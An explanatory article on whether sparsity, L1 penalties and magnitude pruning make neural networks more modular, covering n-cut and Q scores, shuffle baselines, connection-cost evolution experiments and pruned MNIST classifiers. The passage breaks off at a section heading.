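# Sparsity, L1 regularization and pruning as causes of modularity in neural networks

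## What sparsity and modularity mean in a neural network

A neural network is modular to the degree that it divides into largely separate parts. Its sparsity is the share of its weights (the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections) that are exactly zero. Researchers have long suspected that sparsity produces modularity. If training leaves a network with few connections, those connections may form clusters that each handle one part of the task.

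Modularity is of interest mostly for practical reasons. People who study a trained network usually cannot tell how it arrives at its answers, because so many neurons take part in everything at once. A modular network would be easier to study. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that an analyst can inspect the modules one at a time and then combine the findings.

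### The network as a graph

A layered network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. A dense network is one with no weights removed or forced to zero.

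Filan and colleagues look for groups of neurons by turning the network into a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, is a point. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers if the weight between them is not zero, and its strength is the absolute value of that weight, so −0.9 counts as much as +0.9. The graph leaves out biases. In convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, each point is a channel (the output of one filter), and an edge's strength is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link its two channels.

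This graph is an imperfect picture of what the network computes. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the outputs exactly the same, but it changes the graph and any score that depends on it. Filan and colleagues corrected for this only in the experiments where they trained networks specifically to be clusterable.

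### Ways to make a network sparse

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, spread the process over training so that the network could recover from each round of cuts. At regular intervals their program sorts the weights of each layer by size and switches off the smallest with a mask of zeros and ones, until the layer reaches the sparsity due at that moment. The masked weights receive no updates, while the others go on training. The sparsity follows a cubic curve:

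s(u) = b + (a − b)(1 − u)³

Here a is the starting sparsity, b is the final sparsity and u is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed. Sparsity rises quickly at first, when the network has plenty of redundant connections, and more slowly as fewer remain. Filan and colleagues used this schedule to go from 50% to 90% sparsity. Halfway through, sparsity is already 85%.

Zhu and Gupta pruned networks to make them smaller, not to study modularity. They removed seven eighths of the weights of InceptionV3, an image classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 74.6%. They also remarked in passing that the zeroed weights show no specific structure because the weights start out random. They did not test this claim, but much of the later research on pruning and modularity in effect does.

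The L1 penalty adds λ Σ|w| to the loss and the L2 penalty adds λ Σw², where the sums run over all the weights w and λ sets the strength. The L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with the same force, λ, however small the weight is. The L2 penalty pulls with a force of 2λ|w|, which weakens as the weight shrinks. For the same λ, the two pulls are equal at a weight of 0.5, but at 0.001 the L1 pull is 500 times as strong. The L1 penalty therefore drives many weights to zero or close to it, while the L2 penalty makes weights small but rarely zero.

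Neither penalty counts the nonzero weights. That count, called the L0 norm, would be the natural thing to penalize, but it changes in whole-number jumps, so training has no gradient to follow. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around this by using random gates that switch weights on and off. For suitable gates, the expected value of the penalized loss varies smoothly, so training can lower it.

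Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead set a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and tightened the limit during training, until their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. They still computed updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight could return if an update made it large enough.

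Dropout, which is used in many of the same experiments, switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any single neuron. It does not permanently remove any weights, so a network trained with dropout alone stays dense.

### Structural modules and functional specialization

A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. Functional specialization is the degree to which one part of a network does one sub-task and not the others. Researchers can find structural modules from the weights alone, but to find specialization they have to run the network. They usually do this with ablation, which means switching off part of the network and checking which tasks it can no longer do. The standard of proof, borrowed from neuroscience, is a double dissociation, in which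 switching off one part impairs task A but not task B, and switching off another part impairs task B but not task A.

Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. Two groups of units with almost no connections between them may both receive the whole input and both learn the whole task. Even a few connections may be enough to mix their work, since signals can cross them repeatedly. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) proposes that structural modules become functional ones only if the paths through the network, over several steps, respect the boundaries between modules. Béna and Goodman (2025) provide direct evidence of the gap in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They built networks out of two modules and found only weak specialization even when structural modularity was above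 0.4, where the maximum is 0.5.

Specialization can also exist where the graph has no modules. Suppose one task depends on the sum of two neurons' activities and another on their difference. Switching off either neuron harms both tasks, but the tasks are still separable, because we can erase the sum and keep the difference.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this in recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another. They trained the networks on eleven simple cognitive tasks and scored how cleanly ablation separated two unrelated tasks. In networks with the S-shaped tanh function, the score was 0.00 when they switched off groups of neurons. It rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the coordinates and switched off combinations of neurons, such as sums and differences. They trained the rotation to separate the tasks,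 but that search alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because a similar search for the best assignment of whole neurons reached only 0.08. Networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, scored 0.59 without any rotation.

The choice of nonlinear function thus affects whether specialization lines up with individual neurons. A graph whose nodes are neurons cannot show specialization that lies along combinations of neurons, so failing to find clusters in the graph is weak evidence that the network lacks separate functions.

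### N-cut and Q

To say how well a graph divides into groups, one needs a score. Let the degree of a neuron be the total strength of its edges, let vol(X) be the sum of the degrees in group X, and let W(X, rest) be the total strength of the edges that lead out of X. For a division into k groups, the n-cut (short for normalized cut) is

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. Dividing by volume discourages splits that isolate a single neuron. Von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* that minimizing the cut alone often separates one point from all the others. A neuron on its own has no edges inside its group, so it adds 1 to the n-cut, the most that any group can add.

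Filan and colleagues explain that n-cut can also be read as a probability. If you pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of the edge-ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by k. Their experiments mostly use 12 groups, so the score can run from 0 to 12, and an n-cut of 9 means a three in four chance that the edge leads out of the group. Many of the trained networks in their study score between 8 and 10, which indicates only a mild tendency to cluster.

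Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so in practice nobody can do it exactly for large graphs. Researchers instead use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Von Luxburg stresses that the result is not guaranteed to be close to the best one. A published n-cut is therefore the score of the division the algorithm found, which may not be the lowest possible.

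The smallest useful example has two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, C and D. The straight connections, A–C and B–D, have weight 0.9, and the crossed ones, A–D and B–C, have weight 0.1, so every neuron has degree 1. If the groups are {A, C} and {B, D}, each has a volume of 2, and the edges between them have a total weight of 0.2. The n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2, the lowest possible for any two groups here. Half of that, 0.1, is the chance that a random walk leaves its group in one step.

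The other common score, Q, is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, gives the argument for the subtraction: few edges between groups mean little in themselves, and what matters is whether there are fewer than one would expect. For a graph with L edges,

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups, l is the number of edges inside a group and d is the sum of its neurons' degrees. The fraction d/2L is the group's share of all edge-ends, and its square is the chance that an edge with randomly placed ends would have both of them in the group. For weighted graphs, strengths take the place of counts. In the example, 90% of the connection strength lies inside the groups and chance would put 50% there, so Q is 0.4. With two groups Q cannot exceed 0.5, and with k groups it cannot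 exceed 1 − 1/k.

*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates one Q from a recurrent network's weight matrix and another for its functional organization, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

### Why the scores need a baseline

Any uneven set of weights can be clustered to some degree, because the algorithm can draw cluster boundaries through the weak connections. Pruning makes this easier, since cutting a zero weight adds nothing to the n-cut. A pruned network may therefore have a low n-cut because of how many weights are zero and how much the rest vary in size, regardless of where those weights are in the network.

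Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral found the same problem earlier in graphs in general. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, they considered a random graph of 200 points in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge. A random division into seven groups leaves about 8 edges inside each group. The best division puts about 36 inside each, which gives a Q of nearly 0.5 even though the graph was built without modules. There are so many possible divisions that one of them is bound to match chance patterns in the edges.

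The best Q is higher in sparser graphs. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) sets out the proof that the best Q of a random graph is of the order of 1/√(np), where n is the number of points, p is the probability of an edge, and np is roughly the number of edges per point. Removing nine edges in ten at random therefore raises the scale of the best Q about threefold, as long as each point keeps more than one edge on average. Layered networks are not random graphs of this type, so the exact factor will differ, but there is little reason to expect the effect to vanish. McDiarmid and Skerman also warn against comparing a division with random divisions of the same graph, because random divisions have a Q below zero on average and the comparison is likely to give a false positive. The fair comparison is with the best division of a randomized graph.

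Filan and colleagues make this comparison with a shuffle baseline. They randomly rearrange the weights within each layer of the trained network, cluster the result with the same algorithm and record its n-cut, and they repeat this 50 times. The shuffled networks have the same sparsity and the same weights in every layer as the trained one, so a difference in n-cut must come from where training placed the weights. A trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles by chance about 2% of the time. Absolute clusterability means a low n-cut, and relative clusterability means an n-cut lower than that of the network's own shuffles. Pruning can increase absolute clusterability without increasing relative clusterability, as it did in their small convolutional networks.

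They also tried a variant that leaves the zeros in place and shuffles only the nonzero weights. This tests whether the strengths of the remaining connections matter beyond which connections pruning left in place.

In the four-neuron example, the trained network's n-cut of 0.2 is no evidence that training arranged the weights, because a third of all possible arrangements have the same n-cut. There are six ways to place two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1 on the four connections. In two of them, the strong weights share no neuron, and the n-cut is 0.2. In the other four, the strong weights meet at one neuron. The best division then splits off the neuron that has only weak connections, for an n-cut of 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8, or about 1.05. No division of these four arrangements gives a Q above zero. Larger networks allow a much sharper test. With about a thousand hidden neurons, the n-cuts of a network's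 shuffles often differ by only a few hundredths, so even a modest gap between the network and its shuffles can be statistically clear.

Two questions about sparse networks remain. Does sparsity cause modularity beyond the clustering that the same weights would show if randomly shuffled? And when a pruned network has modules, did they already exist in the dense network, or did pruning create them?

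## Why a cost on connections could produce modules, and when it would not

The idea that pressure to limit connections leads to modules comes from neuroscience. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) traces it to Santiago Ramón y Cajal's work of 1899. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, so a brain that limits its wiring might divide into clusters as a side effect. The same reasoning applies to an artificial network if training penalizes its connections.

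### The argument

The starting premise is that the task splits into parts that need little information from each other. For example, suppose a network is given two pictures side by side and must identify what is in each. What is in the left picture does not depend on the right one, so the network can process them separately.

If so, a connection between the neurons that handle the left picture and those that handle the right one does little to lower the loss. But this assumes that different neurons already handle the two pictures. If every neuron handles both, nearly every connection helps with both tasks, so removing useless connections is not enough to produce modules. The penalty on connections must also be lower for a separated network than for a mixed one, and training must be able to get from the mixed one to the separated one.

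A cost on connections removes the ones that contribute least, provided that it pushes weak connections all the way to zero and doesn't just shrink everything. The remaining connections form one structural module for each part of the task if the lowest-cost network for the whole task consists of separate lowest-cost networks for the parts. That condition can fail if the parts require some of the same computation.

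### Evolved networks with a connection cost

Clune and colleagues tested the argument with simulated evolution. Each network had eight inputs representing the pixels of a small retina, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to detect whether both sides contained an object. They scored each network on all 256 possible input patterns. The networks had up to three hidden layers, and random mutations added connections, removed them or changed their weights. They ran the simulation 50 times with a connection cost and 50 times without, each time evolving a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

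In the runs without a cost, only accuracy decided which networks reproduced. In the runs with a cost, the cost also counted in a random 25% of comparisons between two networks. In those comparisons, one network beat another only if it was at least as good on both accuracy and cost, and better on at least one. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections, after the program placed the neurons to minimize that sum. A connection's weight did not affect its cost, so this cost is closer to the L0 norm than to an L1 penalty.

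| | With connection cost | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Median accuracy of the best network | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 56% | 0% |
| Runs with neurons that solve each side perfectly | 39% | 0% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 3 | 65 |

Clune and colleagues suggest that the connection cost improved accuracy because it left fewer weights to get right and because a mutation in a modular network disturbs less of it. They also searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at nearly every combination, including many that had high connection costs and were not modular at all, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modules. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, lower cost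 went with higher modularity, and the lowest-cost solution to this task consists of separate parts.

A cost on connection length could produce clusters just because the left inputs sit next to each other. To check this, Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the inputs, and the median Q was still 0.35. A cost on the number of connections, regardless of length, gave similar results. When mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, but there was no selection for low cost, the networks became neither sparser nor more modular.

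Connection length may matter more when the cost is high. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) studies networks whose neurons learn positions in space. Modularity kept rising as the penalty got stronger when the penalty grew with distance, but seemed to peak at a weaker penalty in the networks without a distance cost.

Evolution can also produce sparse networks without an explicit cost on connections. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, 2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Multiplying tends to keep weak connections weak, and it led to sparse networks. These networks became modular when the goal was also modular, meaning that particular groups of inputs affected particular groups of outputs. Adding random numbers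 produced neither sparsity nor modules except in special situations. This supports the premise about the task, because multiplicative mutations produced sparsity, but modules also required a modular goal.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that networks evolved with a connection cost were hierarchical as well as modular.

### Why L1 separates variables and L2 does not

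Networks trained by gradient descent usually have an L1 or L2 penalty instead of selection. A small example shows how the two penalties differ when each hidden unit carries a mix of both inputs. A linear network has to copy two inputs to two outputs through two hidden units. In the aligned solution, each hidden unit carries one input. Four of the eight weights are 1 and the other four are 0, so the sum of the absolute weights and the sum of the squared weights are both 4.

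Rotating the hidden units by 45 degrees makes one carry the sum of the inputs and the other their difference, each divided by √2. The network still copies its inputs perfectly, but all eight weights now have a size of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

L2 cost: 8 × (1/√2)² = 4

L1 cost: 8 × (1/√2) ≈ 5.66

The aligned network consists of two chains with no connection between them, and the rotated network has no modules at all. The L2 penalty is the same for both, as it is at every angle. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows more generally that L2 penalties leave the hidden layer of this kind of linear network free to rotate. The L1 penalty at an angle θ is 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). It falls steadily as θ moves from 45 degrees to either 0 or 90, where it is lowest and each unit carries one input. Training can therefore move from a mixed arrangement to a separated one without making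 any errors on the way, as the argument requires.

The L1 penalty also has a threshold below which it holds a weight at exactly zero. Suppose that the loss, as a function of a single weight w, is ½h(w − a)². Here a is the value that the task alone would give the weight, and h measures how quickly the loss rises away from that value. Adding a penalty moves the minimum:

With λ|w|: w = 0 if |a| ≤ λ/h; otherwise w moves toward zero by λ/h

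With λw²: w = a · h/(h + 2λ)

With h = 1 and λ = 0.1, the L1 penalty turns a weight of 0.08 into 0 and a weight of 0.9 into 0.8. The L2 penalty turns them into about 0.067 and 0.75, and no strength of L2 penalty would make either of them zero. For other loss functions, a weight at zero stays there under the L1 penalty as long as the slope of the loss there is less than λ. The L1 penalty therefore removes the connections that contribute least, in the sense that it keeps a connection only if a small weight on it lowers the loss by more than λ per unit of weight.

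The same threshold can trap a network in a poor arrangement. If the weights into and out of a hidden neuron are all zero, changing any one of them has no effect on the output. The loss then has no slope with respect to these weights, so none of them will grow back, even if the neuron would be useful. The final arrangement therefore depends on the order in which connections disappeared, and it may not have the lowest penalty.

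Noise can have much the same effect as an L1 penalty. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) calculates how much noise adds to the loss of a linear network when each neuron's noise grows with its activity, as it does in many biological neurons. If only one input is active at a time, the extra loss for each hidden neuron is proportional to the sum of its squared outgoing weights times the sum of its absolute incoming weights. In the copying example, these products add up to 2 for the aligned network and about 2.83 for the rotated one. A network with such noise would therefore do better with its inputs separated, even without a penalty on its weights.

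### Costs on activity instead of connections

Rotation does not change the L2 penalty in a linear network whose activities can be positive or negative. Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, which changes the result. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) ask when each neuron will respond to only one of the variables behind the data, a property called disentanglement.

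Their basic theorem assumes that the variables are independent, with the same variance and the same range, from −a to a. It also assumes that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant baseline, and is never negative. Finally, it assumes that the total variance of the activities is fixed, so the network can't save energy by setting every activity to zero. Under these conditions, in every code that minimizes the average squared activity, each neuron responds to at most one variable.

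The reason is the baseline each neuron needs to keep its activity from going negative. Suppose a neuron responds to two variables with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. Because the variables are independent, they will sometimes both take the values that lower its activity most, so it needs a baseline of 1.4a. A neuron with a single weight of 1 has the same variance but needs a baseline of only a. The baseline energy is 1.96a² in the first case and a² in the second. In general, the baseline is a times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights, which is the same sum that an L1 penalty uses. Requiring activity to be nonnegative therefore makes a squared penalty on activity behave like an L1 penalty on weights.

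A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the variables, but its published version contained an error. In the corrected version, Whittington and colleagues add the assumption that activity is a linear function of the variables and show that the theorem is false without it. Their counterexample has four neurons that carry the positive and negative parts of two rotated combinations of the variables. Every neuron mixes both variables, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear code (2/3 versus 4/3), with read-out weights of the same total size.

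The same calculation also gives an energy of 2/3 if the four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of the original variables. When neurons can split a signal this way, rotation again adds no cost, so this cost no longer favours separation. ReLU outputs the positive part of its input, so the claim that this cost favours separation in ReLU networks depends on experiments.

Those experiments give it some support. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on data made from six independent variables. The networks formed a separate sub-network for each variable only when training combined nonnegative activity with penalties on both squared activity and squared weights. Deep ReLU networks separated the variables in every layer when the data were linear mixtures of them, but only in the later layers when the inputs were a nonlinear distortion of those mixtures.

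They also tried sparsity penalties, and the penalty on weights did not separate the variables. The inputs may explain why this result differs from the copying example. In that example, each input was one of the variables, whereas in their supervised experiments each input was a random mixture of all six. An L1 penalty favours hidden units with few input connections, but if each input is already a mixture, a unit with few connections may still depend on many variables. This seriously restricts the connection-cost argument, because the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence are rarely the variables that matter for the task.

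Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, drop the assumption that the variables are independent. They study a linear autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input from a hidden layer, with nonnegative activities and a cost on squared activity and squared weights. For two variables s₁ and s₂, measured from their averages and oriented so that neither reaches further below its average than above it, the cheapest code separates them if and only if

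(min[w₁s₁ + w₂s₂])² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. The minimum runs over the data, and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average of the product.

The formula compares the baseline of a mixed neuron with the baselines of two separate ones. Suppose both variables run from −1 to 1 and are uncorrelated, and a neuron adds them with equal weights. If both can be −1 at the same time, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, which has a cost of 4, while two separate neurons have a total cost of 2. If the lowest sum that ever occurs is −1.2, the mixed neuron has a cost of only 1.44, which is lower than that of the separate neurons. Separating the variables therefore lowers the cost only if their extreme values occur together, so that on a plot of one variable against the other, the data reach far enough into all the corners.

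Separate neurons can therefore encode correlated variables, as long as the extreme combinations occur. In one test, Dorrell and colleagues deleted a single data point from a corner, and the optimal code went from separate to mixed. This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction; when they allowed small errors, very rare combinations stopped mattering. They found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Removing corner combinations from the training data led to mixed neurons, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not.

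The condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty. All codes in which the variables lie at right angles have equally small squared weights, whether or not the codes are rotated, so only the activity cost distinguishes between them. Neither theory is therefore about sparse connections, and Dorrell and colleagues say that connection sparsity still needs to be studied. Their result does add that whether a task splits can depend on the training data. Two logically separate sub-tasks may still end up in the same neurons if the data never contain certain combinations.

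### Where the argument fails

Sparsity alone does not force a graph to have clusters. In an expander graph, each point has only a few edges, yet every division into large groups cuts a substantial share of the edges. For the best expanders with ten edges per point, no division into two groups has an n-cut below 0.4, however large the graph is. A random division into halves has an n-cut of about 1. With a million points, such a graph lacks more than 99.99% of its possible edges. At three edges per point, the lower bound drops to about 0.06, which is consistent with the high Q of very sparse random graphs. Expanders do not generally have the layered form of a neural network, so they are only a proof of principle. Still, they show that high sparsity is not enough to infer modules, because modules depend on which connections a cost removes.

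A cost on connections can also make a network less modular. Suppose two sub-tasks both depend on detecting an edge at the same place in an image, and a detector needs ten input connections. Two separate detectors, each with one output connection, use 22 connections in total. One shared detector with an output to each sub-task uses 12, so the cost favours sharing, which links the two parts of the network. Separation uses fewer connections only when the sub-tasks have little to share, and many real tasks have a lot in common in their early stages.

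Sharing components can reduce circuit size even when the sub-tasks have no inputs in common. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) describes a theorem by Uhlig about logic circuits. If a function is as hard to compute as any with the same number of inputs, a circuit that computes many copies of it, each on its own inputs, need not be much larger than a circuit for one copy. So the smallest circuit is not a row of separate modules, even though the task splits perfectly. The theorem matters only for functions so hard that circuit size grows almost exponentially with the number of inputs, and the functions that neural networks learn are presumably much easier. Still, it shows that the premise about side-by-side solutions does not always hold.

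Sharing and separation may also occur at different depths in the same network. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that sparse training made weights more selective for particular tasks mainly in the deeper layers. One would expect this if the tasks share their first processing steps, but the result does not establish that this is the reason.

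Finally, a task may have no separable parts, in which case any modules that a cost produces cannot correspond to sub-tasks. Clune and colleagues tested a task that they considered non-modular because it requires information from every input. The network had to detect whether any four pixels on the retina were on. The connection cost still raised Q, though to a lower level than on the original task. The new task may be more separable than they intended, since a network could count the "on" pixels on each side and add the two counts. But they also found that randomly generated networks, which solved no task, tended to be more modular when their connection costs were lower. Some of the rise in Q from 0.18 to 0.42 on the original task was therefore probably unrelated to its two halves. Better evidence that the cost separated the sub-tasks is that the left and right inputs ended up in different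 modules in 56% of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without one.

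## Magnitude pruning and clusterability in image classifiers

Clune and colleagues penalized connections in their simulations, whereas magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Weak connections between groups of neurons would be among the first removed, so pruning could plausibly produce modules too.

Filan and colleagues ran the main experiments on whether pruned image classifiers are more clusterable than the same networks with their weights shuffled. Their 2021 paper replaced *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which describes a failure that the later paper omits.

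### The main experiment

Most of the networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 400,000 weights. Each learned to classify images from either MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothes, shoes and bags.

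Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each setting, each for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) and then for another 20 while pruning raised its sparsity from 50% to 90%. Just before pruning and again at the end, they divided each network into 12 groups by spectral clustering and compared its n-cut with those of 50 shuffles. The gap in the table is the average n-cut of the shuffles minus that of the networks.

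| Training | n-cut of networks | n-cut of shuffles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, before pruning | 10.024 | 10.165 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, after pruning | 8.880 | 9.183 | 0.30 |
| MNIST with dropout, before pruning | 9.97 | 10.30 | 0.33 |
| MNIST with dropout, after pruning | 8.350 | 9.247 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, before pruning | 9.884 | 10.080 | 0.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, after pruning | 8.687 | 9.032 | 0.35 |
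| Fashion-MNIST with dropout, before pruning | 9.698 | 10.052 | 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST with dropout, after pruning | 8.110 | 9.131 | 1.02 |

In all eight rows, each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles. Untrained networks of this kind have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

On MNIST without dropout, the network's n-cut fell by 1.14 during pruning. The n-cut of the shuffled networks fell by 0.98, so about 86% of the drop came from sparsity and the sizes of the remaining weights, regardless of their arrangement. The other 0.16 is the amount by which the gap between the trained network and the shuffled ones grew, from 0.14 to 0.30. Accuracy was 98.0% before pruning and 98.4% after.

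The two measurements are 20 epochs apart, so some of the growth in the gap could come from longer training instead of pruning. A later experiment on vision transformers, described below, controlled for this.

### Dropout

Dropout alone increased the gap on MNIST about as much as pruning alone did, and the two together increased it far more. This is surprising because a neuron trained with dropout cannot rely on any particular input, so one would expect it to spread its weights over many neurons in the previous layer, which should make the network harder to divide. The shuffles of the pruned networks have almost the same n-cut with dropout (9.247) as without it (9.183), so dropout seems to have changed the positions of the strong weights more than the variation in weight size.

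*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) found a similar effect with a different method. It grouped hidden neurons by how similarly they function, rather than by how strongly they are connected, and scored the groups with Q. Dropout raised the score sharply, while weight penalties had modest effects.

Research on noisy neurons offers one possible explanation. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, networks with three hidden layers learned four unrelated functions, each with its own input. The networks kept the four functions apart when each neuron's noise grew with its activity, but not when the noise had a constant size. Dropout noise also grows with activity, because switching off a more active neuron removes more from the signal.

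This explanation can't be complete. Suppose the linear network from the previous section copies two uncorrelated inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss that dropout adds for each hidden neuron is proportional to the neuron's average squared activity times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. That product is 1 for every hidden neuron, whether the network separates the inputs or mixes them. Dropout therefore doesn't favor separating the inputs in this network, so any such effect in the image classifiers must depend on their nonlinear functions.

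### Random labels

Training could make a network clusterable whether or not the network learns anything. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks' accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. Before pruning, their n-cuts were the same as those of untrained networks. After pruning, the average n-cut was 9.336, compared with 9.326 for the shuffles, and none of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Training for 1,000 epochs before pruning gave the same result (9.332 and 9.331). The results in the 2020 paper, which used 4 groups and 320 shuffles, were less clear. One of the ten networks trained for 1,000 epochs had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, as did three of the ten trained with dropout.

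The result changed when the networks could memorize the labels. Filan and colleagues reduced the data to 3,000 random images and trained for 100 epochs before pruning and 100 during it. All ten networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and all ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.746, compared with 9.154 for the shuffles. With dropout, the average accuracy was only 21%, and six of the ten networks passed the test. They conclude that clusterability develops as a network learns or memorizes, rather than automatically.

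The memorization result poses a problem for the argument that modules reflect the parts of a task. Random labels have no sub-tasks in the usual sense, yet the gap was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for MNIST. Memorizing 3,000 unrelated images may be easy to divide, because different neurons can store different images, but the experiment did not check whether the clusters did this. Either way, a lower n-cut than its shuffles have is not enough to show that a network has found meaningful parts in its task.

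### Which weights remain and how strong they are

A pruned network could be more clusterable than its shuffled versions because of which connections remain or because of how strong they are. To separate these two explanations, Filan and colleagues compared networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with and without dropout, to shuffled versions that kept the zero weights in place.

The shuffles that kept the pattern of remaining connections had lower n-cuts than the full shuffles, so pruning had left connections in places that favour clusters. The trained networks had lower n-cuts still, so the strengths of the remaining weights added to the clustering. The pattern had a much larger effect in the networks trained with dropout.

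Zhu and Gupta remark that the zeroed weights show no specific structure. This seems true of the networks that could not learn their random labels, but not of the ones that learned to classify images.

### Tasks designed to have separate parts

If clusters come from different neurons doing independent work, tasks with independent parts should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues tested this by placing two images side by side, each squeezed to half its width. In the "same" version, both images belong to one class, and the network names that class. In the "different" version, the network adds the two class numbers and gives the last digit of the sum. A network could solve the "different" version by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end. The table shows the averages after pruning.

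| Paired images | n-cut of networks | n-cut of shuffles | Gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same | 8.923 | 9.036 | 0.11 | 99.5% |
| MNIST, different | 8.460 | 9.181 | 0.72 | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, same | 8.447 | 8.800 | 0.35 | 94.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, different | 8.637 | 9.046 | 0.41 | 72.4% |

The MNIST results fit the prediction well, but the Fashion-MNIST results hardly do. There the gaps are almost equal, and the networks that had to process two different images have the higher n-cut. Filan and colleagues therefore claim only that the "different" task increases relative, not absolute, clusterability.

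Pruning doesn't affect this result consistently either. Before pruning, the gap was larger for different images than for the same ones, by 0.38 on MNIST and 0.23 on Fashion-MNIST. Pruning increased this difference to 0.61 on MNIST but reduced it to 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST. The two versions of the task also differ in difficulty, as the accuracies show, and a network can solve the "same" version by looking at only one half. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having two independent parts.

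Another task gave a larger gap than any of these. The networks received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials. Each polynomial was the sum of a different selection from nine terms such as x, y² and x²y², so a network could compute the terms separately and add them up at the output. The separable parts of this task are therefore intermediate results that many outputs share. The gap was 0.38 before pruning and 1.29 after (8.009 against 9.301).

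Filan and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of MNIST and images of vertical lines that the network had to count. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for MNIST alone. If different regions of a network specialized in different kinds of input, the mixture should have had a lower n-cut than either dataset alone. The n-cut was 8.26 when digits and lines had separate sets of labels, which would seem to make separation easier. Filan and colleagues doubt that these results apply more widely, because the line images are artificial and the networks trained on them with dropout generalized badly.

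### Where pruning fails to produce relative clusterability

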